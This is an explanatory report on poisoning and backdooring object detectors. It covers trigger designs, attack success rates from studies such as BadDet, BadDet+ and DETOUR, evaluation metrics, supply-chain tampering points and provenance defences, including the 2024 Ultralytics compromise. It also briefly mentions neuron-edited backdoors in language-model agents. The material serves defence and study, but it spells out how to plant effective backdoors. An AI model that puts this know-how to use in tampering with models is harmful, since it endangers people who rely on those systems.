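# Detecting Data and Weight Poisoning in Deployed Computer-Vision Models

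## Object detectors, poisoning and backdoors

An object detector is a model that finds the objects in an image and returns a box, a class label and a confidence score for each one. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and software that analyses medical scans use object detectors. A detector's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions of numbers adjusted during training, so someone who can change the training examples or the weights can change how it behaves. Data poisoning means changing training images or annotations so that the trained model misbehaves. Artifact poisoning means tampering with the weights, the computation graph, the model file or the code that loads it, all of which the developer ships.

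Some poisoned models perform poorly. Others carry a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a patch, an object or a change to the whole image. Without it, the model works about as well as an unpoisoned one, which makes it difficult to vet before deployment.

### What a detector returns

Given an image from a camera above a road junction, showing a stop sign, two pedestrians on the crossing and a parked van, a detector might return four predictions, one of them "pedestrian, this rectangle, 0.91". *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as mapping an image x to a set of K triples (ĉ, b̂, ŝ): predicted class, bounding box and confidence. The operator picks a confidence threshold, and the rest of the system ignores every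 prediction below it, so a pedestrian whose score falls below the threshold, say from 0.91 to 0.2, is effectively undetected.

Testers judge whether a box is in the right place by comparing it with the box a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the annotator's box around the left-hand pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box would pass a test with a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.75.

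The four final predictions come from a much longer list. A detector produces many overlapping candidates for the same pedestrian, which non-maximum suppression (NMS) then filters. In its common form, NMS keeps the most confident candidate, deletes others of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats the process with the most confident one left. If two people are walking shoulder to shoulder, this can delete the box for one of them even with no attacker involved. Some backdoor checks work directly on the pre-NMS predictions, which are the candidates that exist before this step.

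How a model produces those candidates depends on its design. A one-stage detector such as YOLO computes boxes and class scores directly from a dense map of image features. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then uses a separate classification head to label and adjust each region. Both designs produce pre-NMS predictions that a scanner (a tool that examines a finished model for a backdoor) can use. But a scanner that looks for disagreement between the proposal stage and the classification head needs a two-stage model, because a one-stage model doesn't have these separate stages.

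The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, testers rank the detector's boxes by confidence. A box counts as correct if its class is right, its IoU with an annotated object is high enough, and no earlier box has been matched to that object. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the detector returns five pedestrian boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, is 1, 1 and 3/4 at those three boxes. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which contributes zero. Average precision is then (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, although standard tools smooth the precision-recall curve a little differently. The mAP is the mean over all classes, and "mAP@0.5" means that the IoU threshold was 0.5.

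Clean mAP is this score on images without a trigger, and it can be high even in a thoroughly compromised model. Wang and colleagues trained a large pool of detectors to test their scanner, and kept a backdoored model only if it scored above 0.6 mAP@0.5 on clean images and below 0.05 on images with the trigger.

### Poisoned, backdoored or merely fooled

ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from targeted poisoning, of which the backdoor is the most common form. To degrade the junction detector's overall performance, an attacker might mislabel a tenth of the pedestrians in the training set. The detector then misses pedestrians everywhere and its clean mAP drops. Ordinary testing should catch this unless the attacker also corrupted the test annotations.

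In the best-known backdoor demonstration, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University poisoned the training data of a traffic-sign model in 2017 so that a Post-it note on a stop sign acted as a trigger. According to The Register's *Boffins bust AI with corrupted training data* (2017), the model mistook the marked sign for a speed-limit sign but still recognised clean signs correctly. In an object detector, a trigger can also make bounding boxes vanish, appear or move.

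An effective trigger rarely appears in normal operation, because frequent appearances would damage accuracy and make users suspicious. *TrojAI* makes this point on a page about the research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. A trigger can still look natural, as in IARPA's example of a model that separates soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes triggers that work only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour, as well as filters that tint the whole image. A tester who puts random stickers on stop signs is therefore unlikely to find the right trigger.

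The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. For object detectors, the rate depends on whether an example is an image or a box. If an attacker changes one box in each of 100 images in a hypothetical set of 10,000 images with 70,000 boxes, the rate is 1% by image and about 0.14% by box. The rates in the literature can be very small. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks at 1% in language-model recommender systems and at 0.005% in other settings, though neither figure is for an object detector.

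The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects or images on which the backdoor has its intended effect. It is meaningful only when compared with the same rate for a clean model, because a sticker that covers half a sign will cause some failures anyway. The ASR does not have to be close to 100% for a backdoor to be useful, since an attacker who can walk past the camera every day may be content with 30%. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition built around one image classifier with 16 backdoors. Patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of images, while ordinary objects such as a fork, a sandwich or a chair worked on roughly 18% to 43%.

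An adversarial example can look like a backdoor from outside, but the attacker changes only the input, after searching for a pattern that fools a finished, untampered model. The training data and weights are exactly what the developer intended, so inspecting the model's origin will reveal no tampering. Reese and colleagues report that backdoors and adversarial examples behave very similarly, and that their test team had to train its models to resist adversarial examples to keep the two phenomena separate. Ordinary training can also produce a weakness that works like a trigger, though nobody planted it (a natural trojan). For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Some of the alarms in the programme came from badly trained networks that nobody had tampered with.

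### Who could tamper, and where

Many parties handle the junction detector before it reaches the camera, starting with those who supply its training images. Whoever runs a website or publishes a dataset controls the images and sometimes the labels. *CBV* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, assumes an attacker who posts a poisoned dataset on a public repository and knows nothing about the models others will train on it. Large image collections are often lists of links, and Reese and colleagues recount a warning from the 2023 Black Hat security conference that an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and serve new content from it. IEEE Spectrum reported that researchers from ETH Zurich, Google, Nvidia and Robust Intelligence showed that web-scale poisoning is practical with limited technical skill, though they had found no evidence that anyone had done it.

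A labelling contractor controls the boxes and class names but usually cannot change the images, though control of the labels may be enough to plant a backdoor. In what Reese and colleagues call a semantic backdoor, the attacker leaves the images unchanged and mislabels those that contain a chosen feature, such as a red car. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists laboratory work in which poisoned annotations made physical objects act as triggers for object detectors. In clean-label poisoning, by contrast, the labels are correct and no single example looks suspicious, so a reviewer who checks only the labels will find nothing.

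Most teams adapt downloaded base weights rather than train from scratch, so the publisher of those weights controls what the adapted model inherits. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a laboratory attack on image backbones that does nothing until the user has customised the model. The trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before customisation, the same as in a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards on standard image tests. A clean scan of the download therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor in the customised model.

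During training, engineers, cloud administrators and anyone with stolen credentials can access the data, the code and the resulting weights at once. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites work by IBM's X-Force team showing that intruders with valid credentials could poison training data or exploit production pipelines on platforms including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that when several parties train a shared model, one malicious participant can send crafted updates that spread a poisoned version to everyone.

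Engineers then convert the trained model to suit the target hardware. Whoever controls the conversion tool or the build machine controls the computation graph, and Reese and colleagues describe backdoors that sit in the architecture, such as in a malicious pooling layer, and need no poisoned data. Conversion can also introduce problems without an attacker. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers compiled the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the public model repository, without modifying them, and then searched for trigger-like patterns using an 80% success threshold. The patterns they show are fairly large, so this is closer to a natural trojan than to sabotage, but checking only the original model could miss the problem.

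When a model is being distributed, the attacker may be the uploader of a lookalike model, an intruder at the hosting company or someone with write access to the buyer's own storage. Each could replace the entire file. Researchers at the security firm Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, according to Reese and colleagues. Small edits can also suffice. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor made by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no retraining. That experiment concerned language-model agents and does not show how easily the method would work on an object detector.

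These risks return with each update, because it brings new street images and new annotators, and the new weights file passes through the same storage and accounts. Approval of version one is therefore only weak evidence that version two is safe. *Safety in Embodied AI* also includes an attack that flips bits in the memory of the machine running a vision model, so a model can be vulnerable even if its weights file never changes.

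### What the defender may hold

How much of this a defender can check depends on what the supplier provides. A defender who has the training images and annotations can search them for poison and, if necessary, retrain without it. This is the strongest position in theory, but buyers often receive no data, and IARPA calls the large public datasets behind many models impractical to secure or monitor.

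A scanner with access to the weights can also look for statistical anomalies in them or attempt trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that would activate a backdoor if the model had one. A trusted copy of the original base weights helps a great deal. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's researchers consider comparison with the unmodified original necessary for reliable detection and recommend it before deployment and after every update.

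A few clean images are easier to obtain. Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has a small set of them, the class frequencies of the training data and the model's pre-NMS predictions, but no access to the weights. Their attacker controls both the poisoned samples and the training process. These assumptions may fit the case of buying a model from an untrusted supplier.

Defenders are in the weakest position when they have only query access, meaning they can submit images and get back the final boxes. They cannot inspect the weights or the candidate boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) discarded. They can measure mAP on clean images and test suspected triggers, but these tests will expose a backdoor only if one of the guesses is close enough to the real trigger.

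### Cases outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a backdoored vision model in real use. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They added that testing models from public repositories with the programme's detection methods had not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Later in 2026, Microsoft said it had not observed attackers using its neuron-editing technique either. The Post-it on the stop sign, BadBone and the edited neurons are demonstrations by researchers.

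Investigators have confirmed cases of malicious code in models and in the software used with them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports real malware in models on Hugging Face, including one that opened a remote-control connection to an attacker's server. Hugging Face removed that model within two days. In December 2024, attackers also inserted a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a software package that many YOLO users install. Both cases are artifact poisoning in the broad sense and could have given an attacker the access needed to alter weights, but neither involved a trigger in an image.

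People have corrupted what models learn in practice, mostly outside computer vision. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, cites Microsoft's Tay chatbot, whose behaviour users quickly changed in 2016. Reese and colleagues mention attempts to shift Gmail's spam filter and a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. The intern's case is perhaps the most relevant to object detectors because it involved legitimate access and the training process, but few details are public.

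It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a recorded vision case should be. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners because so little was known about attacks on machine-learning systems in practice. A working backdoor leaves accuracy intact and may be triggered only a few times. If it made a detector miss a pedestrian at the junction, the failure would look like any other missed detection, and an operator who traced it to a trigger might have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The record therefore supports treating a backdoor as an unlikely explanation for any one detector's failure, but the malware cases show that attackers already reach some of the places from which they could plant one.

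## What a poisoned detector does and how to measure it

A backdoored detector makes the same kinds of mistake as a clean one. It gives an object the wrong class, misses it or draws a box around nothing, and some backdoors ruin the output for the whole image. The backdoor causes these mistakes when the trigger is present, so an investigator who suspects that a particular sticker is the trigger can compare images with and without it. The result depends heavily on what the investigator counts as a successful attack.

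### Wrong labels, missing objects and boxes around nothing

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) adapted backdoors from image classifiers to object detectors. They altered some of the training images and annotations but not the training procedure, and trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on the public image datasets PASCAL VOC (20 object classes) and COCO (80 classes). Their trigger was a small chessboard patch, and their main target class was "person".

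A patch on an object can make a poisoned detector assign it the wrong class. At the junction, an operator would see a correctly placed box around the parked van, labelled "person". This attack worked on 59% to 88% of objects, depending on the detector and the dataset. Chan and colleagues also built a global version, in which one patch in the corner of the image relabels everything in view, and this worked on 47% to 76% of objects. The wrong labels had an average confidence above 0.8, so a stricter confidence threshold would not remove many of them. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) includes a variant that shifts every label to the next class in the list, and an engineer could easily mistake the result for the effect of a faulty label file.

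If the backdoor hides people instead, the operator sees a pedestrian on the crossing with no box. The patch lowers the detector's confidence until the box falls below the threshold. In BadDet, the average confidence was below 0.22 for hidden people and above 0.75 for people without the patch. The attack hid 55% to 80% of people. The same patch hid fewer than 5% on clean detectors, so it was not simply covering them up. The attack hid only 37% of sheep, which are much rarer in the training images.

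Crowds complicate this effect because a trigger on one person may also fall partly inside the box of the person next to them. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) says this overlap creates a conflict in training, since the detector must ignore one box and keep the other although both contain part of the trigger. The operator may therefore see some pedestrians in a group vanish and others stay.

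Boxes where there is no object were the easiest effect to produce, because the detector only has to learn what the patch looks like, regardless of the rest of the image. A 9×9-pixel patch produced a "person" box more than 95% of the time, with average confidence above 0.95. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) call this a "ghost" detection in *ODPure*. Chan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes for a ghost pedestrian on a highway.

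Some of these effects survive further training better than others. Chan and colleagues poisoned detectors on COCO, then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images, much as a buyer might adapt downloaded base weights. Ghost boxes still appeared on at least 92% of patches and people still vanished 51% to 63% of the time, but relabelling worked on only 14% to 18% of objects. The researchers attribute the drop in relabelling to differences in how the two datasets define some classes. The "tv" class in VOC includes computer monitors, for example, while in COCO it covers only televisions. On this evidence, ghost boxes and missing people pose a greater risk than wrong labels to a buyer who fine-tunes a downloaded detector.

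### Failure of the whole image

*Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two attacks that disable the entire detector when the trigger appears anywhere in view. One floods the image with false boxes. The other makes the detector treat nearly everything as background, so the operator sees a busy junction with hardly any boxes on it. Wang and colleagues call such attacks scene-level.

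On COCO, a Faster R-CNN with the flooding backdoor scored 35.8% mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) on clean images and 0.4% on images with the trigger. With the blinding backdoor, the scores were 36.0% and 6.6%. An unattacked Faster R-CNN lost about four points on the same triggered images, so the trigger patch itself explains little of the drop.

The flood of false boxes also slows the system, because non-maximum suppression has far more candidate boxes to compare. On one graphics card, an unattacked YOLOv5 processed an image in 6.3 milliseconds, while the backdoored version took 137.5 milliseconds when the trigger was present. That is a drop from about 159 frames per second to about 7. In a car, the delay could be dangerous even if later software filtered out the false boxes.

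### Triggers in front of a camera

Most of these experiments add the trigger to the image file, which gives the attacker full control over its size, position and colour. An attacker at the junction has to put something physical in front of the camera, in whatever light there is and at a changing distance and angle. Faint, image-wide patterns are poorly suited to this. Liu and colleagues argue that cameras have difficulty capturing very slight changes, so these patterns are probably more useful to someone who can alter the video between the camera and the detector.

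Everyday objects and clothing are more practical triggers. *CIS-BA* (2025) cites earlier work that used glasses and hats, and other work that used combinations of objects or an object's rotation angle. Rotation has limited use because few kinds of object turn to the required angle in real life. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a particular T-shirt makes its wearer disappear from the detector's output. At a pedestrian crossing, a T-shirt would attract much less attention than a chessboard patch.

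Zhang and colleagues tested how distance and angle affect a backdoor trigger, recording 100 frames at each of five distances between 1 and 5 metres and at each of five angles between 15° and 165°. A chessboard patch activated the backdoor in 93% of frames at the middle angle, in about 16% at the two extreme angles, and in none at the last of the five distances.

A real basketball did much better than the patches, averaging about 75% across the distances and 76% across the angles, and it still worked in 40% of frames at the last distance. But the researchers had trained that detector on varied pictures of basketballs, while the patches had a fixed design, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the varied pictures and how much from using a solid object.

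Tests on traffic signs show a similar gap. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on images with a digital blue square on some of the signs, then tested them on photographs of signs with a physical trigger. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, an older disappearance attack called UBA hid 62% of signs in the digital test but only 15% in the physical one. The success rate of their own attack, BadDet+, fell from 94% to 60% on FCOS and from 98% to 85% on DINO, a transformer-based detector. A digital ASR may therefore overstate how often an attack would succeed on real signs, by an amount that varies with the attack and the detector.

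The trigger's position in the image also matters. Liu and colleagues worked with DETR, another transformer-based detector, and moved the trigger across each test image in steps of 50 pixels. A standard backdoor, trained with the patch always in the top-left corner, relabelled objects in 85% of images when the patch was in that corner, but in only 4% on average over all positions. In a separate test, a patch that worked 87% of the time at its training size of 50 pixels worked less than 10% of the time at 10 pixels. A tester with the right sticker could therefore miss such a backdoor by putting the sticker in the wrong place or holding it too far from the camera.

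Liu and colleagues' DETOUR attack is much less sensitive to the trigger's position than the standard backdoor. They photographed a mug from several angles and added it to training images at varied sizes and positions. Across six attack goals, which included mislabeling objects, hiding them and detecting objects that weren't there, DETOUR's attack success rate averaged 94% with the mug in the corner and 91% over all positions. The standard backdoor also averaged 94% in the corner, but only 21% over all positions. However, the researchers also added the mug to their test images digitally, and they report no trials with a real mug in front of a camera. Given the losses in the traffic-sign tests, 91% is best treated as an upper estimate for a real mug.

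### What ASR and mAP leave out

Chan and colleagues count a relabelling attack as successful if the detector returns a box with the attacker's chosen class in the right place, but the detector may also return the correct label. Non-maximum suppression usually compares only boxes of the same class, so a "traffic cone" box and a "pedestrian" box around the same person can both survive. Dunnett and colleagues found that BadDet often produced such pairs. A car that brakes for any pedestrian box would still brake, but one that keeps only the most confident label for each object might not.

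They therefore add a second measure, the true detection rate (TDR), which is the share of triggered objects whose original class the detector still finds. They also calculate ASR object by object, making a separate copy of the image for each object in which only that object has the trigger. In a relabelling attack, ASR is the share of these objects for which the detector returns the attacker's class. In a disappearance attack, it is the share for which the detector no longer returns the original class. A box counts only if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5.

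Suppose a tester suspects that a sticker makes the detector label objects at the junction as traffic cones. The image contains a stop sign, two pedestrians and a van, so the tester makes four copies and puts the sticker on a different object in each. The results below are hypothetical, and every box shown meets the IoU requirement and a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Object with the sticker | Boxes returned for it | Attacker's class found? | True class found? |
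|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | traffic cone 0.95, stop sign 0.64 | yes | yes |
| Left pedestrian | traffic cone 0.93, pedestrian 0.71 | yes | yes |
| Right pedestrian | traffic cone 0.90 | yes | no |
| Van | van 0.88 | no | yes |

The per-object ASR and the TDR are both 3/4, or 75%. Only the pedestrian on the right has lost the correct label, so the attack has replaced one label in four. If the tester reported ASR alone, the backdoor would look three times as effective at replacing labels as it is.

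Counting by image would make the attack look even stronger. Liu and colleagues' formula for relabelling counts an image as a success if at least one object gets the wrong class. If the tester put stickers on all four objects at once and the detector returned the same boxes, this image would score 100%. DETOUR's 85% for relabelling is therefore not comparable with the 99% that BadDet+ reaches on some detectors.

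When an attack is meant to hide objects, the per-object definition can make it look more successful than it is. The pedestrian on the right would count as having vanished because the "pedestrian" label is gone, even though a "traffic cone" box is still there. Objects that the detector misses without any sticker would also count, so a tester should run the unaltered image first.

mAP can mislead in both directions. Suppose the detector finds both pedestrians but also returns three misplaced "pedestrian" boxes with higher confidence. The correct boxes are now fourth and fifth in the ranking, where precision is 1/4 and 2/5. Average precision for pedestrians is (0.25 + 0.4) / 2, or about 0.33, compared with 1 without the extra boxes. These figures are again assumed. The score has dropped by two-thirds and nobody has disappeared.

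Dunnett and colleagues found this pattern in UBA, whose original evaluation relied on mAP. On FCOS, the per-object ASR was 28.65%, so the detector still found more than 70% of the triggered objects, even though mAP with the trigger present was only 4.89%. The low mAP came partly from duplicates and phantom boxes near the objects, which the researchers think result from zero-size boxes in the poisoned annotations. On DINO, the same attack had an mAP of 0.19% and an ASR of 97.88%, so the detector missed nearly all the triggered objects.

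In the opposite case, a serious attack barely changes the score. When Chan and colleagues put the trigger on every person in the COCO test images, their backdoored Faster R-CNN lost 80% of the people. Average precision for the "person" class fell from 56.8% to 11.2%, but mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9% to 36.1% because the other 79 were hardly affected. Anyone testing a suspected trigger should look at the score for each class, and preferably at individual objects. Scene-level attacks are an exception, since they affect every class and mAP captures the damage well.

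### BadDet+ and the attacker who controls training

Dunnett and colleagues designed BadDet+ to remove the true label as well as add the false one. Unlike BadDet, which changes only the training data, BadDet+ also changes the training process by adding a penalty when the detector confidently gives a triggered object its original class. The same method can relabel objects as the attacker's class or hide them by making the detector treat them as background.

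They compared the two relabelling attacks on COCO, using three detectors:

| Detector | BadDet ASR | BadDet TDR | BadDet+ ASR | BadDet+ TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 99.28% | 2.78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 99.45% | 3.18% |
| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 97.27% | 1.54% |

The older attack has a slightly higher ASR than BadDet+ on every detector. But on FCOS it left the correct label on about three-quarters of the triggered objects, while BadDet+ left it on fewer than 3%. In the disappearance tests, BadDet+ hid at least 96% of objects, and clean mAP was about one point below normal on FCOS and Faster R-CNN and six points below on DINO.

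The attacks were again weaker on physical traffic signs. With fixed trigger positions, BadDet+ left the true label on 19% to 44% of signs, depending on the detector. BadDet on Faster R-CNN had a physical ASR of 94%, but its TDR was 99%, so the detector still reported the correct label for almost every sign.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that data poisoning alone is an unreliable way to plant a strong backdoor in a detector. FCOS and Faster R-CNN still returned some true labels even at a 100% poisoning rate. Raising the rate also did little to strengthen the data-only disappearance attacks without a large loss of clean accuracy, which ordinary testing could reveal.

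They attribute this to how detectors learn. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several candidate boxes to each annotated object during training, so the effect of a false label is spread across them and some keep the old class. DINO and YOLO match one candidate to each object, which concentrates the effect. Hiding an object is harder because its candidates have to become background, and the detector already has so many background candidates that a few poisoned ones have little effect.

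The researchers' own results include exceptions to this conclusion. On YOLOv5 trained on traffic signs, BadDet reached an ASR of 97% with a TDR of 3% by poisoning only the data. This was better than BadDet+, so the general finding offers little reassurance to an organisation that uses YOLO. UBA, which also poisons only the data, hid 98% of objects from DINO in the COCO tests. Attacks that create ghost boxes don't require changes to the training process either, and Dunnett and colleagues did not try to improve on existing ones.

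BadDet's main experiments altered 10% to 30% of the training images, far more than the tiny fractions that have worked against some other kinds of model. An outsider who adds a few poisoned images to a public dataset is therefore less likely to succeed than a labelling contractor who handles a large part of the data.

An attacker who controls training avoids many of these limits. BadDet+, Detector Collapse and DETOUR all assume an attacker who runs the training, such as a model supplier or an outsourced training service. This attacker need not hand over the poisoned data, and Detector Collapse changes no labels. A buyer who inspects a clean dataset supplied with the model therefore cannot tell from the dataset alone whether the supplier used it or what else happened during training. Training time is also unlikely to reveal the attack. The BadDet+ penalty added about 12 minutes to each pass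 through COCO on YOLO, and no more than two minutes on the other three detectors.

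## Checking where a model came from

Provenance records are verifiable statements of where a file came from and how it was made. They can make it harder for a supplier to hide what it trained a detector on. When the team that runs the junction camera downloads a new version of its detector, the team can trace the file back to the training images, then make sure that the camera keeps loading the file it approved.

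### From the file to the training data

The team first computes a hash of the weights file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit produces a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The team then pins the file by writing its hash into the deployment settings, which specifies the exact bytes the team examined. A label such as "latest" can't do this, because someone can point it at another file. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that pinning protects against altered files, redirected links, corruption and compromised storage. Pinning does not show that the file was safe when the team pinned it.

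A detector usually comes as several files, including a configuration and a list of class names. An attacker who reordered the class names could relabel every object without changing the weights, so a signature should cover all the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for such signatures, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. The supplier lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key. The deploying team's software then checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

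If everything matches, nobody has changed the files since the supplier signed them. An intruder at the hosting company, with the kind of access that Wiz's researchers gained at Hugging Face, could replace the weights but could not produce the supplier's signature for them. The signature does not reveal changes made before signing, however. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and adding another attestation at publication.

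Anyone can sign a file, so the team must also check that the signer is the supplier. Some suppliers sign with long-lived keys, but anyone who steals one can use it to sign malicious models. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, can use short-lived certificates instead. The signer proves an identity, such as a company account or a build workflow, through a login provider. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore records the identity and signature in a public transparency log, which verification software checks. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the expected identity and login provider as inputs. The team should get both from its contract with the supplier, because an attacker who controls the download page could list a different identity there.

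The team's rules should specify the model's name and version as well as the signer. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls storage could substitute an older or different model from the same supplier, and its signature would still be valid. For example, if the supplier had released version two to fix a backdoor in version one, the attacker could serve version one again.

So far the team knows who released the files but not how that supplier made them. To find out, it needs a build attestation, a signed statement that links the detector's hash to the process that produced it. The statement is often in the in-toto format and might name the training workflow, the exact code version and the hashes of the inputs. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, defines levels of rigor for such a process. An attestation that a build service generates automatically is better evidence than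 one written by hand, but both depend on the honesty and security of whoever controls the signing identity.

The team can use the inputs listed in the attestation to trace the model's origins further back. For the junction detector, these inputs should include the hashes of the base weights and the dataset version. The team repeats the same checks on each, finding out who signed the base weights and which images and annotations the dataset hash covers. A name such as "COCO plus in-house images" can't replace a hash because it doesn't show which annotations the supplier used.

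The record of a model's origin is often incomplete where an engineer converts the model for the hardware that will run it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied language models compressed for ordinary computers. The developer's signature covers the original weights, but users run a compressed file that usually comes from a third party. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in one popular format to see whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Under the researchers' rules, none of the repositories included enough information to do so. Only 19 stated which release of the conversion software was used.

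The missing information was often small. In four repositories that disclosed their inputs, the published details were not enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. Once Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. A detector converted for a camera chip raises the same problem, though the figures may differ. Its engineers should record the conversion settings and sign both the converted file and a list of its inputs, so that others can repeat the conversion.

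Finally, the camera's software should check the hash whenever it loads the model. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading it into memory. On the serving platform that Kliukovkin studied, another program with access to the same storage could change the file after the first check, and restarting only the model server would not repeat that check. In his tests with files of 14 and 140 gigabytes, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added 7% and 53% respectively. Detectors usually have much smaller weights files, so hashing one at every start should be quick. The check will not detect bits that an attacker flips in memory after loading.

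### What suppliers and platforms do so far

Google (2023) proposed applying Sigstore and SLSA to machine-learning models, and the OMS specification followed in June 2025. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to a CoSAI guide co-edited by an NVIDIA employee.

CoSAI distinguishes three levels of maturity. At the first, an organisation signs model files. At the second, it links those signatures to the models and other components that each model depends on. At the third, it uses detailed attestations to decide automatically which models may run. When CoSAI published its guide in September 2025, the OMS software mainly served the first level, and its developers planned to support signed provenance attestations later. A signature on a detector may therefore identify the supplier without giving information about the training data.

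Organisations that run models have also been slower to adopt signature checks than developers have been to adopt signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcing signatures when a platform downloads a model was still manual. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures in clusters, but operators have to point it at the right models. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models, was still under review.

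Kliukovkin's proposed design refuses to start a model if its signature is missing or the verification software fails. Refusing models without signatures matters because an attacker who can replace the weights can usually delete the signature beside them. The design also has a warning-only mode for organisations that are still introducing signatures. Kliukovkin says this mode provides no integrity guarantee, so the junction team should not count it as a passed check.

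### The Ultralytics compromise of December 2024

In December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of the Ultralytics package for YOLO detectors. The main payload was a cryptocurrency miner, not poisoned weights. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that three versions contained the miner and the other collected information from users' machines.

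| Version | How the attacker published it | Build attestation | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | Project's own workflow, 4 December | Valid | Cryptocurrency miner |
| 8.3.42 | Project's own workflow, 5 December | Valid | Cryptocurrency miner |
| 8.3.45 | Stolen access token, 7 December | None | Code that sent out environment variables and a file listing |
| 8.3.46 | Stolen access token, 7 December | None | Cryptocurrency miner |

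For the first pair, the attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated workflows on GitHub and tampered with the build cache, files that a workflow reuses to save time. The project's legitimate publishing workflow then used the tampered cache, so it built the miner into the package and uploaded the package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The public source code remained clean. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), a public security advisory, the miner ran when a user's program created a YOLO model.

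Users noticed that the published package differed from the code on GitHub and that their processors were running at 100%. According to PyPI's audit log, version 8.3.41 was available for more than 12 hours and 8.3.42 for one hour (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). The developers then released 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, in which Schulz and colleagues found no malicious code. OSV nevertheless lists both as affected, so a team that relies on the advisory would replace them too, which takes little effort.

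The attacker returned with an access token that the project had not revoked and used it to upload versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI. Neither version passed through the project's workflow.

The attestations helped investigators tell these two routes apart. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains that the attestations and Sigstore's logs showed that the first pair had come through the normal workflow, so the malicious code was either in the source repository or had entered during the build. The attestations also contained signed timestamps and the exact version of the source code, which supported the theory that the attacker had used the cache. The second pair had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, which suggested that the attacker had used the token.

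Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build PyPI's attestation system, disagreed. According to Gooding, he pointed out that the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had correctly verified them. The attestations accurately linked each package to a particular workflow and version of the source code, but they did not cover the contents of the cache, which users of the package could not inspect.

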